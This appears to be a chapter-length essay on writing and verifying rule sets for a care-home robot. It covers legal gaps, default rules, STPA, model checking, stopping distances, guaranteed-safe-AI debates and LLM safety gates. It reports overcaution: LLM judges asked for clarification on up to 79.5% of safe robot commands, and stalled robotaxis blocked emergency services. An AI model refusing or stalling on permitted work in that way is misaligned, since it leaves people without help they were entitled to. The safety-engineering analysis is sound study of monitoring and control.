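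A program can check coverage and freedom from deadlock over a finite model, because it needs only the rules and a list of states. To check endorsement, it would also need a record of what the people who wrote the rules want in every case, and no such record exists. Even judges who study a single case can disagree. In *Riggs v. Palmer*, decided in New York in 1889, a man who had poisoned his grandfather claimed the inheritance left to him in the grandfather's will. The statute required only a valid will. The majority refused him the money on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong, while Judge Gray would have let him inherit. Ratti and Rodríguez point out that the new rule the majority used to fill the gap conflicted with the statute.

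Guastini (2020) argues in *Variaciones sobre temas de Carlos Alchourrón y Eugenio Bulygin* that the kind of gap can also depend on how someone reads the rule. If R2 means "bring things to residents" and does not cover anyone else, the visitor's request has no answer. If it means "bring things only to residents", the answer is no, and the question is whether the committee would endorse that answer.

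### A table with 1,024 rows

For a small part of the robot's work, an engineer can write out every case. Take the question of whether the robot should hand over something that a person asks for, and suppose that six facts bear on it under the present rules:

- Someone is asking for an object.
- That person is a resident.
- That person has agreed to be approached.
- The object is likely to hurt them.
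- The robot would have to stand in a fire doorway to hand it over.
- Somebody has fallen in another room, and no nurse has arrived.

The engineer adds four facts that no rule mentions: it is night, the fire alarm is sounding, a nurse is in the room, and the robot is already carrying something. Ten yes-or-no facts give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. A program can produce them by counting from 0 to 1,023 in binary and letting each digit stand for one fact.

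The program then applies the rules to each row. R2 requires the handover if a resident is asking. R1 rules it out if the person hasn't agreed, because the robot has to come within a metre of them. R3 rules it out if the robot should be beside someone who has fallen, R4 if the robot would have to stand in the doorway, and R5 if the object is likely to hurt someone.

| Who is asking | Does R1, R3, R4 or R5 rule out the handover? | Result | Rows |
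|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | The question doesn't arise | 512 |
| A resident | No | Hand it over | 16 |
| A resident | Yes | Conflict with R2 | 240 |
| A visitor | Yes | Don't hand it over | 240 |
| A visitor | No | No answer | 16 |

The last line is the glass of water case. It takes up 16 rows because the four facts that no rule mentions can each be true or false (2⁴ = 16). Adding visitors to R2 would cover all 16 rows but would also turn the 240 rows above them into conflicts.

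Many combinations in the table produce conflicts, but the table doesn't show how often each one occurs. On most tea rounds, the robot's situation would match one of the 16 rows where R2 applies and no other rule conflicts with it.

A table of separate cases can miss a deadlock that the robot reaches through a series of permitted moves. Suppose it drives into a fire doorway, and two residents who haven't agreed to be approached stop just over a metre away, one on each side. Moving would then break R1, and staying would break R4. To find such deadlocks, a program starts from the robot's normal starting positions, follows every permitted move and every move that people in the model can make, and flags any state with no permitted move. The repair in this example applies earlier in the sequence, as a rule that the robot enters a doorway only when the far side is clear.

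The table can also help with endorsement. Alchourrón and Bulygin compare pairs of cases that differ in a single fact. If the rules give both cases the same answer, that fact is irrelevant to the rules, and the committee can consider whether it should be. The engineer can therefore ask the committee about single changes to an ordinary delivery of tea instead of showing it all 1,024 rows. She can ask whether the answer should change at night, during a fire alarm, with a nurse present, or when the robot's hands are full. The committee would probably want the fire alarm to make a difference.

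But this works only for facts on the list. Ownership isn't on it, so a resident's request for her own handbag falls in the same row as her request for her neighbour's. Adding "the object belongs to someone else" splits every row in two and doubles the table to 2,048 rows. With 20 facts, it has 1,048,576. At ten seconds a row, judging them all would take a person about 2,900 hours, or nearly a year and a half of full-time work. A solver can search a table of that size for unanswered cases without writing it out, so human judgement is the slowest step.

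Existing tools for rules in the SLEEC format reduce that work. Someone describes an undesirable behaviour, and the tool looks for a run in which the robot keeps every rule and the behaviour still occurs. Kolyakov and colleagues call a rule set insufficient if it allows such a run. Conflicts need to be resolved first because, as *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) explains, this analysis leaves out unresolved ones. In the care home, a search for harm from hot drinks would skip every case in which R2 and R5 conflict until the committee had resolved that conflict. Somebody also has to think of the undesirable behaviour beforehand, though not of the circumstances that lead to it.

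### Whatever is not forbidden is allowed

Lawyers have long had a remedy for unanswered cases. The legal theorist Hans Kelsen held that whatever the law does not forbid, it permits, so the law can have no gaps. Alchourrón and Bulygin replied that "permitted" has two meanings here. If *S* is a set of rules and *p* is an action, then

*p* is negatively permitted when *S* contains no rule forbidding *p*

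*p* is positively permitted when *S* contains a rule permitting *p*

Kelsen's principle says that whatever is not forbidden is permitted. If "permitted" means only that no rule forbids the action (negative permission), the principle is trivially true and the gap remains. If it means that a rule allows the action (positive permission), the principle would close the gap, but it is true only of systems that contain a rule permitting whatever is not forbidden. Rodríguez points out that logic does not require every legal system to have such a rule. *Mind the (legal) gap* (Barca 2020) discusses a reply by Juan Ruiz Manero and Juan Carlos Bayón, who think that a suitably reinterpreted version of the principle expresses a true and widely shared belief.

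The committee can settle the matter for its own robot by adopting a sixth rule, "The robot may do anything these rules do not forbid". Every row of the table then has an answer. For the visitor's glass of water, the answer is that the robot may bring it or not, so the planner still has no guidance on which to do. The answer for the neighbour's handbag does not change, because R2 already covered it. The new rule makes endorsement worse, because it also permits the robot to read residents' letters, lock the lounge door or vacuum a bedroom at three in the morning.

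The opposite default, which forbids whatever the rules don't permit, avoids those surprises. But it also prevents the robot from moving a chair that blocks a resident's walking frame, unless a rule permits it.

### Stop when unsure

Under a more cautious default, the robot stops, and perhaps asks a person, whenever the rules leave it unsure. This is sensible when standing still does no harm. But a two-legged robot stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints, so cutting its power makes it fall, possibly onto a resident. The care-home robot has wheels and can stop safely in most places, but not in a fire doorway or while holding a tilted cup of hot tea over someone's lap.

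This default worsened traffic in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electricity substation cut power to roughly 30% of the city and put many traffic lights out of action. Waymo's driverless taxis already had a rule for this situation, which was to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also request confirmation before it proceeds. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests that a backlog built up, and cars waiting for a reply added to the congestion.

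SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, a figure missing from Waymo's own account. In at least 63 instances, someone had to retrieve a car manually. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. At a public hearing in March, Waymo apologised but wouldn't disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote operators it had for each car.

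Waymo's driving rule covered dark traffic signals, but the fallback, in which cars requested confirmation before proceeding, relied on somebody answering quickly. That is realistic when one car sends a request but not when much of the fleet does. Waymo had introduced the requests as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked during smaller outages. It has since given its cars more information about power cuts so that they can proceed more decisively. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the prospect of hundreds of robotaxis freezing after an earthquake, flood or fire.

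A care home could have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose it has ten robots and the night nurse needs two minutes to answer each question. If she does nothing else, she can answer 30 an hour, which is plenty when each robot asks once an hour. If a power cut makes each robot ask every ten minutes, 60 questions arrive an hour. After an hour, 30 questions are waiting, and a new one will wait an hour for an answer. Before relying on "ask a nurse", the home would need to work out how many robots might ask at once and what each should do while it waits.

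### What contracts leave out

Employers and lawyers have the same difficulty with contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies the economics of contracts to AI. A complete contract would specify what each side must do in every circumstance, and economists have concluded that people can rarely write one. People can't foresee everything, and thinking through and drafting terms for unlikely events costs more than it is worth. Some facts are also impossible to describe clearly or to prove to a court. Even a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

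Some contracts are incomplete on purpose, because the parties expect to know more later or trust a court to settle what they left open. A care home could likewise start with five rules, run the robot under supervision for a month and then revise the rules. Economists also study who should have the authority to decide when a contract does not cover a situation. A constitution could name that person, such as the nurse in charge of the shift, in one sentence that would apply even to gaps nobody has found yet.

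Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call errors in reward functions, the numerical scores that developers use to train an AI system, "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Rules in plain language are prone to errors for the same reasons. The committee has limited foresight and time, and no sensor can verify whether a resident with dementia has agreed to be approached.

Yet people work under incomplete contracts all the time, usually without trouble. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain this with an example from earlier AI safety research. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Later somebody puts a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over because its reward depends only on boxes. A person paid for each box will walk around the vase, even if her contract never mentions vases. Her contract has implied terms, which come from law, custom and what people around her would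 think of her. She can work out what these terms require, and she knows she may lose money or her reputation if she ignores them.

They argue that writing those norms into the robot would be as impossible as writing the complete contract, because the right answer changes with the circumstances. If the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody minds about the vase, unless it is sacred to the patients. They conjecture that a robust solution needs a machine that can consult human norms as a person does.

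In 2018 that was a research programme. The vase robot had learned from boxes and rewards, but a modern planner has learned from a great deal of human writing, much of it about what people expect of each other. It may well ask who owns the handbag even if no rule mentions ownership. The tests of robot constitutions offer some evidence for this, since Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers matched most of the human labels even without a constitution. For everyday gaps in the rules, such learned knowledge is probably a better remedy than either default rule.

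A planner's learned norms don't replace the whole system that surrounds a human contract, though. A human worker has something to lose, and a court can later decide what the contract implied. Nothing comparable happens to a planner that guesses wrong, unless someone notices and changes the rules or the model. The learned norms are also general, while local customs vary. Borrowing another resident's reading glasses may be normal in one care home and cause conflict in another. If the planner fills the gaps, the committee can no longer tell whether the constitution is complete just by reading it, because the answers depend on both the text and the model.

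### How safety engineers look for what nobody listed

Safety engineers have methods for finding hazards that don't start from a list of past accidents. One is systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT and set out with John Thomas in the *STPA Handbook* (2018). The analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent, such as injury to a resident. They then draw the system as a set of controllers that send commands and receive feedback, with people included. For every command, they consider four ways in which it could lead to a loss, and finally they work out what could cause each one. Applied to handing over a cup, the four ways might produce this:

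| How the action could cause harm | Example | Rule that covers it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot doesn't do it | A thirsty resident can't speak and gets no drink | None, since R2 needs a request |
| The robot does it when it shouldn't | A man with a tremor gets very hot tea | R5 |
| Wrong time or wrong order | The robot lets go before the resident has a grip | None that clearly applies |
| Stops too soon or goes on too long | The robot keeps holding the cup while she pulls at it | None that clearly applies |

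The committee wrote R5 with dangerous objects in mind, but the analysis also finds dangerous ways of handing over a harmless object. Including people in the diagram helps find gaps too. Under R3, the robot must call a nurse and wait. If the nurse's phone has a flat battery, the robot can wait beside the fallen person for hours, because it has no instruction to call somebody else. An STPA of Waymo's service would have included the confirmation sent to a car and the possibility that it arrives too late, though that is easy to see with hindsight. The method prompts analysts to consider the right questions, but they still have to think of the answers, and they won't examine a controller they leave out of the diagram.

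Designers can also reduce the number of situations a robot faces instead of covering them all. Developers of automated vehicles specify an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which they intend the vehicle to work, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. The care home could restrict its robot to the ground floor, in daytime, with the power on and no fire alarm. Fixing the answers to "is it night?" and "is the alarm sounding?" cuts the table from 1,024 rows to 256.

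Conditions can change while the robot is working. If the alarm goes off when the robot is halfway down a corridor, the robot is outside its operating domain even if it stays where it is. It has to detect this and respond safely, so the home needs rules for leaving the domain as well as for working inside it. During the blackout, Waymo eventually suspended its service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, said that regulators should now require proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly.

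ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers harm caused by road vehicles in which nothing has broken. For example, a camera may work as built but fail to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual costume. The standard divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers respond to known hazardous scenarios by redesigning the vehicle or limiting the conditions in which it operates. They look for *unknown hazardous scenarios* through analysis, simulation and driving in varied conditions, but they can't show that they have found them all. They have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low, based partly on how much testing they have done without surprises. Although the standard wasn't written for care homes, its categories fit a constitution well, and a committee would have little basis for claiming that no unknown hazardous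 scenarios remain, since car makers can't show this for their vehicles.

### When to stop amending

The Auto-Amend procedure also finds previously unknown cases, and it stops when the language model generates no more counterexamples. Each counterexample proves that a rule needed revision, but when the procedure stops, this shows only that this particular model, with this prompt, didn't find any more.

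A solver can search a fixed table completely. If it finds no combination of the ten facts without an answer, it has proved that the rules cover every combination of those facts. It can likewise prove that a finite model has no deadlock. This method can't settle endorsement, partly because the amendments keep enlarging the table. The two amendments to R5, for the knitting needles and the razor, each made a new fact relevant, and together they expanded the table from 1,024 rows to 4,096. Each amendment creates new combinations in which the amended rule could go wrong.

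The answers also keep changing as more facts come in. In the curtain rule from *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, a second exception, for distress, overturns the first. Someone who stopped after the first exception would have had no sign that another was missing. Sermanet and colleagues, who devised Auto-Amend, describe common-sense safety constraints as "hard to exhaustively enumerate". In their tests, some constitutions scored worse after amendment.

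A committee can still estimate how many gaps it has missed. Ecologists use the same method to count fish in a lake, and software engineers have borrowed it to estimate how many faults they haven't found. Two groups search for gaps separately. Suppose the nurses find 20, a language model finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The model has found 12 of the nurses' 20, or 60%. If it finds gaps of every kind at that rate, its 30 are 60% of the total, so the total is about 50. The two lists together contain 38 different gaps, so about 12 have not been found.

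That figure is more likely too low than too high. Both groups will tend to find the obvious gaps, which increases the overlap between their lists and makes the lists look more complete than they are. Lists from two language models trained on much the same text would be especially misleading, since the models are likely to miss the same things. The nurses' own records of odd requests and near-accidents would make a better second list.

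## What can be proved before the robot runs

A solver can prove that the rules cover every row of a fixed table, but this proves something only about the text. To prove something about the robot, an engineer also needs a model of how the robot and the people around it get from one situation to the next. The proof then covers every sequence of events the model allows, including ones nobody would think to test.

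Engineers use two main methods: *model checking* for situations that a program can list, such as "the robot is in the doorway", and *reachability analysis* for quantities that vary continuously, such as distance and speed.

### A fire doorway in nine states

Suppose the robot has to get from the lounge to the bedrooms through a fire doorway while one resident is walking about. The model records where the robot is (on the lounge side, in the doorway or on the bedroom side) and where the resident is (on the lounge side, on the bedroom side or elsewhere). That makes 3 × 3 = 9 states. Each step lasts five seconds. In each step the robot follows its program, and the resident may turn up anywhere. With the five-second limit that the translator added to R4, the rule becomes

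`G (in_doorway → X ¬in_doorway)`

which means that a robot in the doorway at one step is never still there at the next.

In the first version of the program, the robot drives into the doorway and then on to the bedroom side, but waits if the resident is standing there. A model checker compares this program with the rule as follows:

1. It converts the rule into an automaton that detects violations, in this case two doorway steps in a row.
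2. It takes the starting state, with the robot on the lounge side and the resident elsewhere, and works out every state that could come next.
3. It repeats this for each new state, keeping a record of the states it has already explored.
4. If it finds a violation, it prints the steps that led there. If it runs out of new states, no run of the model can break the rule.

Here the checker quickly finds a violation in which the robot enters the doorway, the resident steps up to the bedroom side, and the robot waits. Letting the robot enter only when the far side is clear, which seemed a sensible repair for a similar deadlock, doesn't prevent this, because the far side was clear when the robot set off. If the robot instead backs out to the lounge side whenever the resident is in its way, the checker goes through all nine states and the 27 moves between them without finding the robot in the doorway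 for two steps in a row, so R4 holds in this model.

The robot may still never reach the bedrooms, because the resident could step in front of it every time and R4 doesn't require it to arrive. An engineer who also wants to guarantee arrival has to check a second formula, `F bedroom_side`. That check will fail, because the checker will find an endless loop in which the robot enters and backs out.

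Adding a second resident breaks the proof, since the robot can't leave the doorway if a resident stands on each side. Each extra resident triples the number of states. With 20 residents, this one doorway has 3²¹ states, or more than 10 billion. *Reverse Engineering of Middleware for Verification of Robot Control Architectures* (2014) explains that SPIN, a model checker, avoids computing the whole map of states in advance because the map grows exponentially with the number of variables.

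### What the proof takes for granted

Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2016), in *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification*, used the model checker SPIN to check the rules of a real home robot. The Care-O-bot, which has one arm and a tray, worked in a house near Hatfield fitted with more than 50 sensors. It made high-level decisions using 31 if–then rules, such as lowering the tray if it is raised and empty. They translated these rules into a model and added a resident who could do one of six things each hour between noon and 9 p.m. They then checked four requirements, including that the robot eventually goes to the kitchen when the resident sends it there. All four held in the model, and each check took less than 20 seconds.

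The value of these checks depends on the model. Six options an hour describe a person's afternoon in little detail, so Webster and colleagues recorded someone living in the house for about four and a half days and used the log to model more realistic residents. The last version had 133 combinations of activities, such as sitting at the dining table while eating and taking medicine. The model now had more than 4 million states, and each check took about 15 minutes. The requirements still held, but every version had only one person in the house. A visitor could cause a sequence of events that the model doesn't contain.

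The proof also depends on accurate sensors. Webster and colleagues assumed complete accuracy, so the robot's information always matched the actual state of the house. The doorway model makes the same assumption about the resident's location. If the robot's camera misses her, the robot will try to drive on, its collision system will hold it in the doorway, and it will break R4 even though the proof contains no mistake.

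The formula can also leave out part of the requirement, as the one for the shop's refund policy did. Webster and colleagues wanted the robot to remind the resident to take her medicine at 5 p.m. Their formula requires only that, once it is 5 p.m., the robot eventually believes that the medicine is due. They later say the result shows that the robot will always remind the person, but a robot that formed this belief without reminding her would also satisfy the formula.

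A proof can also go out of date. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) points out that home assistant robots may learn new behaviours after they are deployed. A proof about the original program doesn't cover those behaviours.

### Choosing for the right reasons

Researchers in Liverpool and Bristol have applied model checking to robots that must choose the least harmful action. Alan Winfield's group in Bristol had built small robots with a *consequence engine*, a component that simulates each action and evaluates its outcome before the robot moves. One simple scheme scores an outcome 0 if a person is safe, 4 if they are in a collision and 10 if they fall into a hole. A robot may therefore break its rule against collisions to intercept someone walking towards the hole. In physical trials, with other robots playing the humans, the robot saved a single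 "human" every time. With two in danger, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

Trials like these measure how often the robot succeeds, but they can't prove that the engine always picks the best available option. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rebuilt the engine in a form that a model checker could examine. They modelled a 5 × 5 grid with a hole in the middle and two humans, each with a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at every step. They proved that the robot always reaches its goal in this model.

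Dennis and colleagues proved that if the robot believes that a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, that human doesn't fall into the hole. They couldn't prove that the humans never fall in, because only one was always safe, and the other fell in with a probability of 0.71875. The robot's first move always took it to a far corner, which left the hole between it and that second human.

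Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine without the grid. The checker gave it four abstract actions, each of which could lead to any combination of four bad outcomes, making 65,536 cases. Whenever the engine chose an action that was predicted to put a human in the hole, every other action was predicted to do the same. This proves that the engine applies its priorities correctly, but not that the predictions are right, since they come from a simulator. Dennis and colleagues also acknowledge that the engine looks only one action ahead, so it may move into a position where all its remaining options are bad. It treats an outcome as equally bad in every context, and people have to supply the priorities.

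Bremner, Dennis and colleagues came closer to proving something about a working robot in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*. They used two NAO humanoid robots, one playing the human, and ranked plans by a version of Asimov's laws. A program translated the component that chose between plans into a model. A model checker then tested it with every possible combination of beliefs, so the result didn't depend on how the world behaves.

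With two plans to choose from, Bremner and colleagues' model had 1,192 states and each check took less than a minute. With three, they gave up on the checks after a week. They then excluded impossible inputs, such as plan A being safer than B, B safer than C, and C safer than A. This reduced the model to 1,708,076 states, still about 1,400 times as many as with two plans, and the checks finished in 64 to 76 hours.

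The proof shows that the robot chooses correctly given what it believes. Bremner and colleagues write that in an unpredictable world "we cannot show that an agent always does the right thing". In their own demonstration, for example, the robot misjudged walking times and met the "human" from the side. It still prevented the harm, partly because the researchers had set its danger limit at 1.5 m when the danger began at 1 m. They chose that margin by judgement, and the proof doesn't cover it.

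The paper's printed formula for the First Law is also faulty. The paper defines its comparison symbol as "preferable", and under that definition the formula would forbid the robot to choose the plan that is safer for the human. The researchers presumably ran a correct version, since the printed one would have failed the check.

None of these proofs can show that the priorities are right. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes an "ethical Turing test", which compares a machine's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's. This tests the priorities, but only in the dilemmas someone thinks to pose.

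### The undecidability argument

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) argue in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that computers can't do this kind of checking even in principle. In their example, an engineer with a criminal past who claims to have reformed delivers the software that will control a railway's switches, along with its source code. A robot guard must keep her in custody if the software could ever direct a train onto a track where people are working, and release her otherwise. There is a right answer and the guard has all the information, but Englert and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always find that answer.

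The proof starts from the *halting problem*, the task of deciding whether a given program will ever finish on a given input. Suppose a checker could always decide this correctly. Someone could then write a second program that takes any program's text and runs the checker to find out whether that program finishes when given its own text as input. The second program loops forever if the checker's answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When the second program is given its own text, it does the opposite of the checker's answer, so no checker can always be correct.

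To apply this to the railway, the engineer takes any program B and writes software that, on an input of length *n*, runs B for *n* steps and misdirects the train if B has finished by then. This software is dangerous exactly when B eventually finishes, so a guard who could always tell whether software is dangerous could solve the halting problem.

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends this point to any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property. "Never breaks R1" is one of these properties, so nobody can build a checker that gives the right answer for every robot program.

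The care home doesn't need one, because a robot's developers can choose a program that is easy to check, whereas the engineer in the story can make hers as hard to check as she likes. The doorway model has nine states, so a search of it always ends. A monitor that triggers a stop whenever the measured distance falls below a fixed limit contains no loops, and its logic fits on one line. Englert and colleagues accept that an algorithm can settle the halting problem for some programs, and that the cases it can't settle may be rare and artificial.

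A checker can also reject every program that it can't prove safe. In the story this would be a moral failure, because an innocent engineer might stay in custody forever. For a robot it only means that the developers have to rewrite the program. A checker that never approves a dangerous program is still possible despite undecidability, as long as people accept that it will reject some safe ones.

Englert and colleagues reach a similar practical conclusion. They recommend requiring makers of intelligent machines to supply a specification, the software, and a proof that a computer can check. Finding such a proof may be very hard, but checking it is mechanical.

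A planner built on a vision-language model always finishes if its answers have a maximum length, because the model does a limited amount of computation for each word. The main difficulty in verifying it is the number of possible inputs. Even at 100 × 100 pixels, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible black-and-white images, far more than any computer could try.

### How early the robot has to stop

R1 is a rule about distance, so it suits reachability analysis. The engineer starts from the present positions and speeds and calculates the smallest gap that could result. She assumes the worst case the model allows, in which the person walks straight at the robot and the sensor overestimates the gap by its largest possible error. If the robot stops in time in that case, it also stops in time in every milder one.

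ISO/TS 15066 has a formula for this. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, which covers the installation of industrial robots, incorporated that specification's material on robots that work beside people. A care-home robot comes under a different standard, ISO 13482, but the physics is the same. In simplified form, the distance the robot needs is

*S* = *v*ₕ(*T*ᵣ + *T*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*T*ᵣ + *v*ᵣ²/(2*a*) + *Z*

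The person's speed *v*ₕ is 1.6 m/s, which the specification assumes if nobody measures it. The robot's speed *v*ᵣ is 1 m/s, its reaction time *T*ᵣ is 0.3 s, and it brakes at *a* = 2 m/s², so it needs *T*ₛ = *v*ᵣ/*a* = 0.5 s to stop once the brakes are on. The sensor error *Z* is 0.1 m. The full formula also includes how far a hand can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it, which is taken as zero here.

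| Part of the distance | Robot at 1 m/s, reaction 0.3 s | Robot at 1 m/s, reaction 2 s | Robot at 0.5 m/s, reaction 0.3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person walks while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.28 m | 4.00 m | 0.88 m |
| Robot moves before the brakes act | 0.30 m | 2.00 m | 0.15 m |
| Robot moves while braking | 0.25 m | 0.25 m | 0.06 m |
| Sensor error | 0.10 m | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Total | 1.93 m | 6.35 m | 1.19 m |
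| With R1's 1 m added | 2.93 m | 7.35 m | 2.19 m |

The formula is designed to prevent contact, so the last row adds the metre that R1 requires. To come to rest before the gap falls to 1 m, a robot at full speed must trigger the stop when it measures a gap of 2.93 m.

If the stop had to wait for a slow planner, as in the 2-second column, the robot would have to stop for anyone within 7.35 m who hadn't agreed to be approached, so it would hardly move in a busy lounge. A fast, separate monitor is therefore worth having even if the planner never makes a mistake.

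The proof is only as reliable as the numbers in it. A visiting grandchild running toward the robot at 3 m/s covers 2.4 m in the 0.8 s the robot needs to stop, and the robot covers another 0.55 m. Together they close 2.95 m, so a child who starts slightly closer than that hits the robot just before it stops.

The calculation also assumes that the robot can see the person from 2.93 m away. If a resident steps out of a bedroom 1.5 m ahead, the robot can't guarantee R1's one-metre distance at any speed. Even when it is barely moving, she can cover 0.48 m before it reacts. With the sensor error and R1's metre added, the robot needs 1.58 m. The home would have to put sensors at the bedroom doors or accept a shorter distance there.

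### A rule that binds only the robot

Suppose the robot stops in time, but the person keeps walking and comes within a metre of it. This violates R1 as written, although the robot has done nothing wrong.

Control engineers have a precise way to describe such a rule. For each state *s*, they calculate a *safety value*, which Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, define as the closest a system comes to failure when it does its best to avoid it. For R1 that is

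*V*(*s*) = max min (*d* − 1)

where the minimum is over time and the maximum is over everything the robot could do. The minimum is R1's robustness score, so *V* is the best score that the robot can achieve from that state. The states with *V* ≥ 0 form the *safe set*. If the person can move as she likes, R1's safe set is empty. She walks at 1.6 m/s and the robot drives at 1 m/s, so she gains 0.6 m every second even if it flees. No controller can guarantee R1, however good it is.

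The committee therefore has to reword the rule so that it binds only what the robot does: "Within 1 m of anyone who has not agreed to be approached, the robot must not move, except to move away." In symbols:

`G ((¬agreed ∧ d < 1) → (stopped ∨ moving_away))`

The stopping-distance calculation proves this version under its assumptions, because the robot stops before the gap falls to 1 m and then stays still. Without the exception for moving away, a resident who stood beside the robot could trap it in a fire doorway.

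Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) did the same for cars in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. No driver can guarantee that they will never be in an accident, since someone else may cause one, so the paper's rules aim to ensure that the automated car never causes one.

The new wording protects residents less well. A robot parked in a narrow corridor obeys the rule even when a woman who is afraid of it has to squeeze past. The manufacturer will like a rule that it can prove the robot follows, but the committee wrote R1 to protect people like her. The committee would need another rule about where the robot may stop, such as "Never park where people have to pass within 1 m".

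### The dispute over guaranteed safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework for producing proofs of this kind for AI systems in general. It has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may only limit the probability of harm, not rule it out. The paper's main argument is that testing covers only the situations testers try, so it is a weak basis for trusting very capable systems.

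In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) objects that a proof is about symbols, not the physical world. It can guarantee something about the world only if engineers also have an accurate model and accurate measurements of the starting conditions. Dickson thinks neither is feasible for the threats that worry people most.

Defenders of the approach can reply that a model needn't be accurate if its errors only make the robot more cautious. The stopping-distance proof assumes a limit on how fast people move, but nothing about why they walk or where they are going. The home can raise that limit to allow for running children if it accepts a robot that stops more often.

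This reply works for R1 and R4 but not for R5. To prove that the robot never hands over anything likely to hurt someone, an engineer would need a model of what a particular resident will do with a pair of scissors. A model that assumes the worst would stop the robot from handing over almost anything, and a more realistic one would have to predict a person's behaviour. Dickson's objection is strong here, and even a much better verifier wouldn't weaken it, because the difficulty is in the world model.

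### Learned controllers

Learned controllers raise a similar problem. For a small network with a few numerical inputs, a program can prove limits on the output by carrying the range of possible inputs through each step of the calculation. Suppose a learned controller sets the robot's speed to max(0, 0.5*d* − 0.5) m/s, where *d* is the gap in metres. For every gap between 1.2 m and 1.4 m, the speed is then between 0.1 and 0.2 m/s. In large networks, the ranges tend to widen from layer to layer until they are useless, though better verifiers can slow the widening. Camera input is even harder to verify, because an engineer can specify "every gap between 1.2 m and 1.4 m" but not "every image that contains a fallen person".

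Recent work on VLAs therefore estimates the safety value instead of calculating it. In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) trained a separate network to estimate it from camera images. They trained the robot's policy only to succeed at its task where the estimate was comfortably positive, and only to get back to safety everywhere else. The underlying safety judgements came from a vision-language model that scored images on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle was.

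Across five sets of navigation and manipulation tasks, Tayal and Nambi's method reduced the total safety cost, a measure of violations, by an average of 57% compared with an earlier method, SafeVLA. The success rate rose by 13 percentage points. An exact safety value would amount to a proof, but a learned one has errors from limited data and from the model that scored the images. They therefore present their safety results as measurements.

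Pandya and colleagues used a similar estimate to correct the actions of language-model agents in simulated driving and online shopping. Refusing to act isn't always safe, so their system also learns what to do instead. It too relies on approximation, and they tested it only in simulation.

To prove today that the robot will keep the reworded R1, an engineer would do better to assume that the learned policy might command anything, and prove that a simple monitor and the brakes enforce the rule regardless. The 2.93 m calculation already takes this approach, since it assumes nothing about the policy except the robot's top speed.

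## Enforcing the rules while the robot moves

A stop that triggers at 2.93 m can enforce a rule about distance, but most of the care home's other rules depend on things a distance sensor can't measure. Engineers therefore put checks at several points between the request and the motors. A check near the request can use the meaning of its words, and a check near the motors can use data about the arm's movement, but neither has both kinds of information.

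### Judging the request

The easiest check to build is a second call to a language model that judges each request against the constitution, as AutoRT's filter does. Such a check might stop the robot from bringing scissors to a resident who is confused this evening, a case no formula for R5 would cover, but it has no effect once it has approved the request.

A model used alone in this way can be far too cautious. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) tested two models that had to allow each robot command, reject it, or ask a person for more information. Neither model allowed any of the 100 unsafe commands, but GPT-4o asked for more information on 48.2% of the safe ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 79.5%. Even a command like "bring the towel from the shelf" could lead to a question. Both models are old, and newer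 ones may be less cautious.

Obi and colleagues built a system called SafeGate to do better. A language model still looks for hazards, but an ordinary program makes the decision. The model works through a grid of 12 questions, which combine three sources of danger (the task, the surroundings and the person served) with four types of harm (physical, psychological, operational and consequential). It also lists what it doesn't know. Software then matches each hazard to a template, written by people, that states how to prevent it. The program applies fixed rules to the result:

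- If nothing can prevent a severe hazard, such as throwing a knife at someone, reject the command.
- If the library has no template for a hazard, hold the command until a person writes one.
- If critical information is missing, or the model is unsure about a critical hazard, ask.
- Otherwise, authorise the command.

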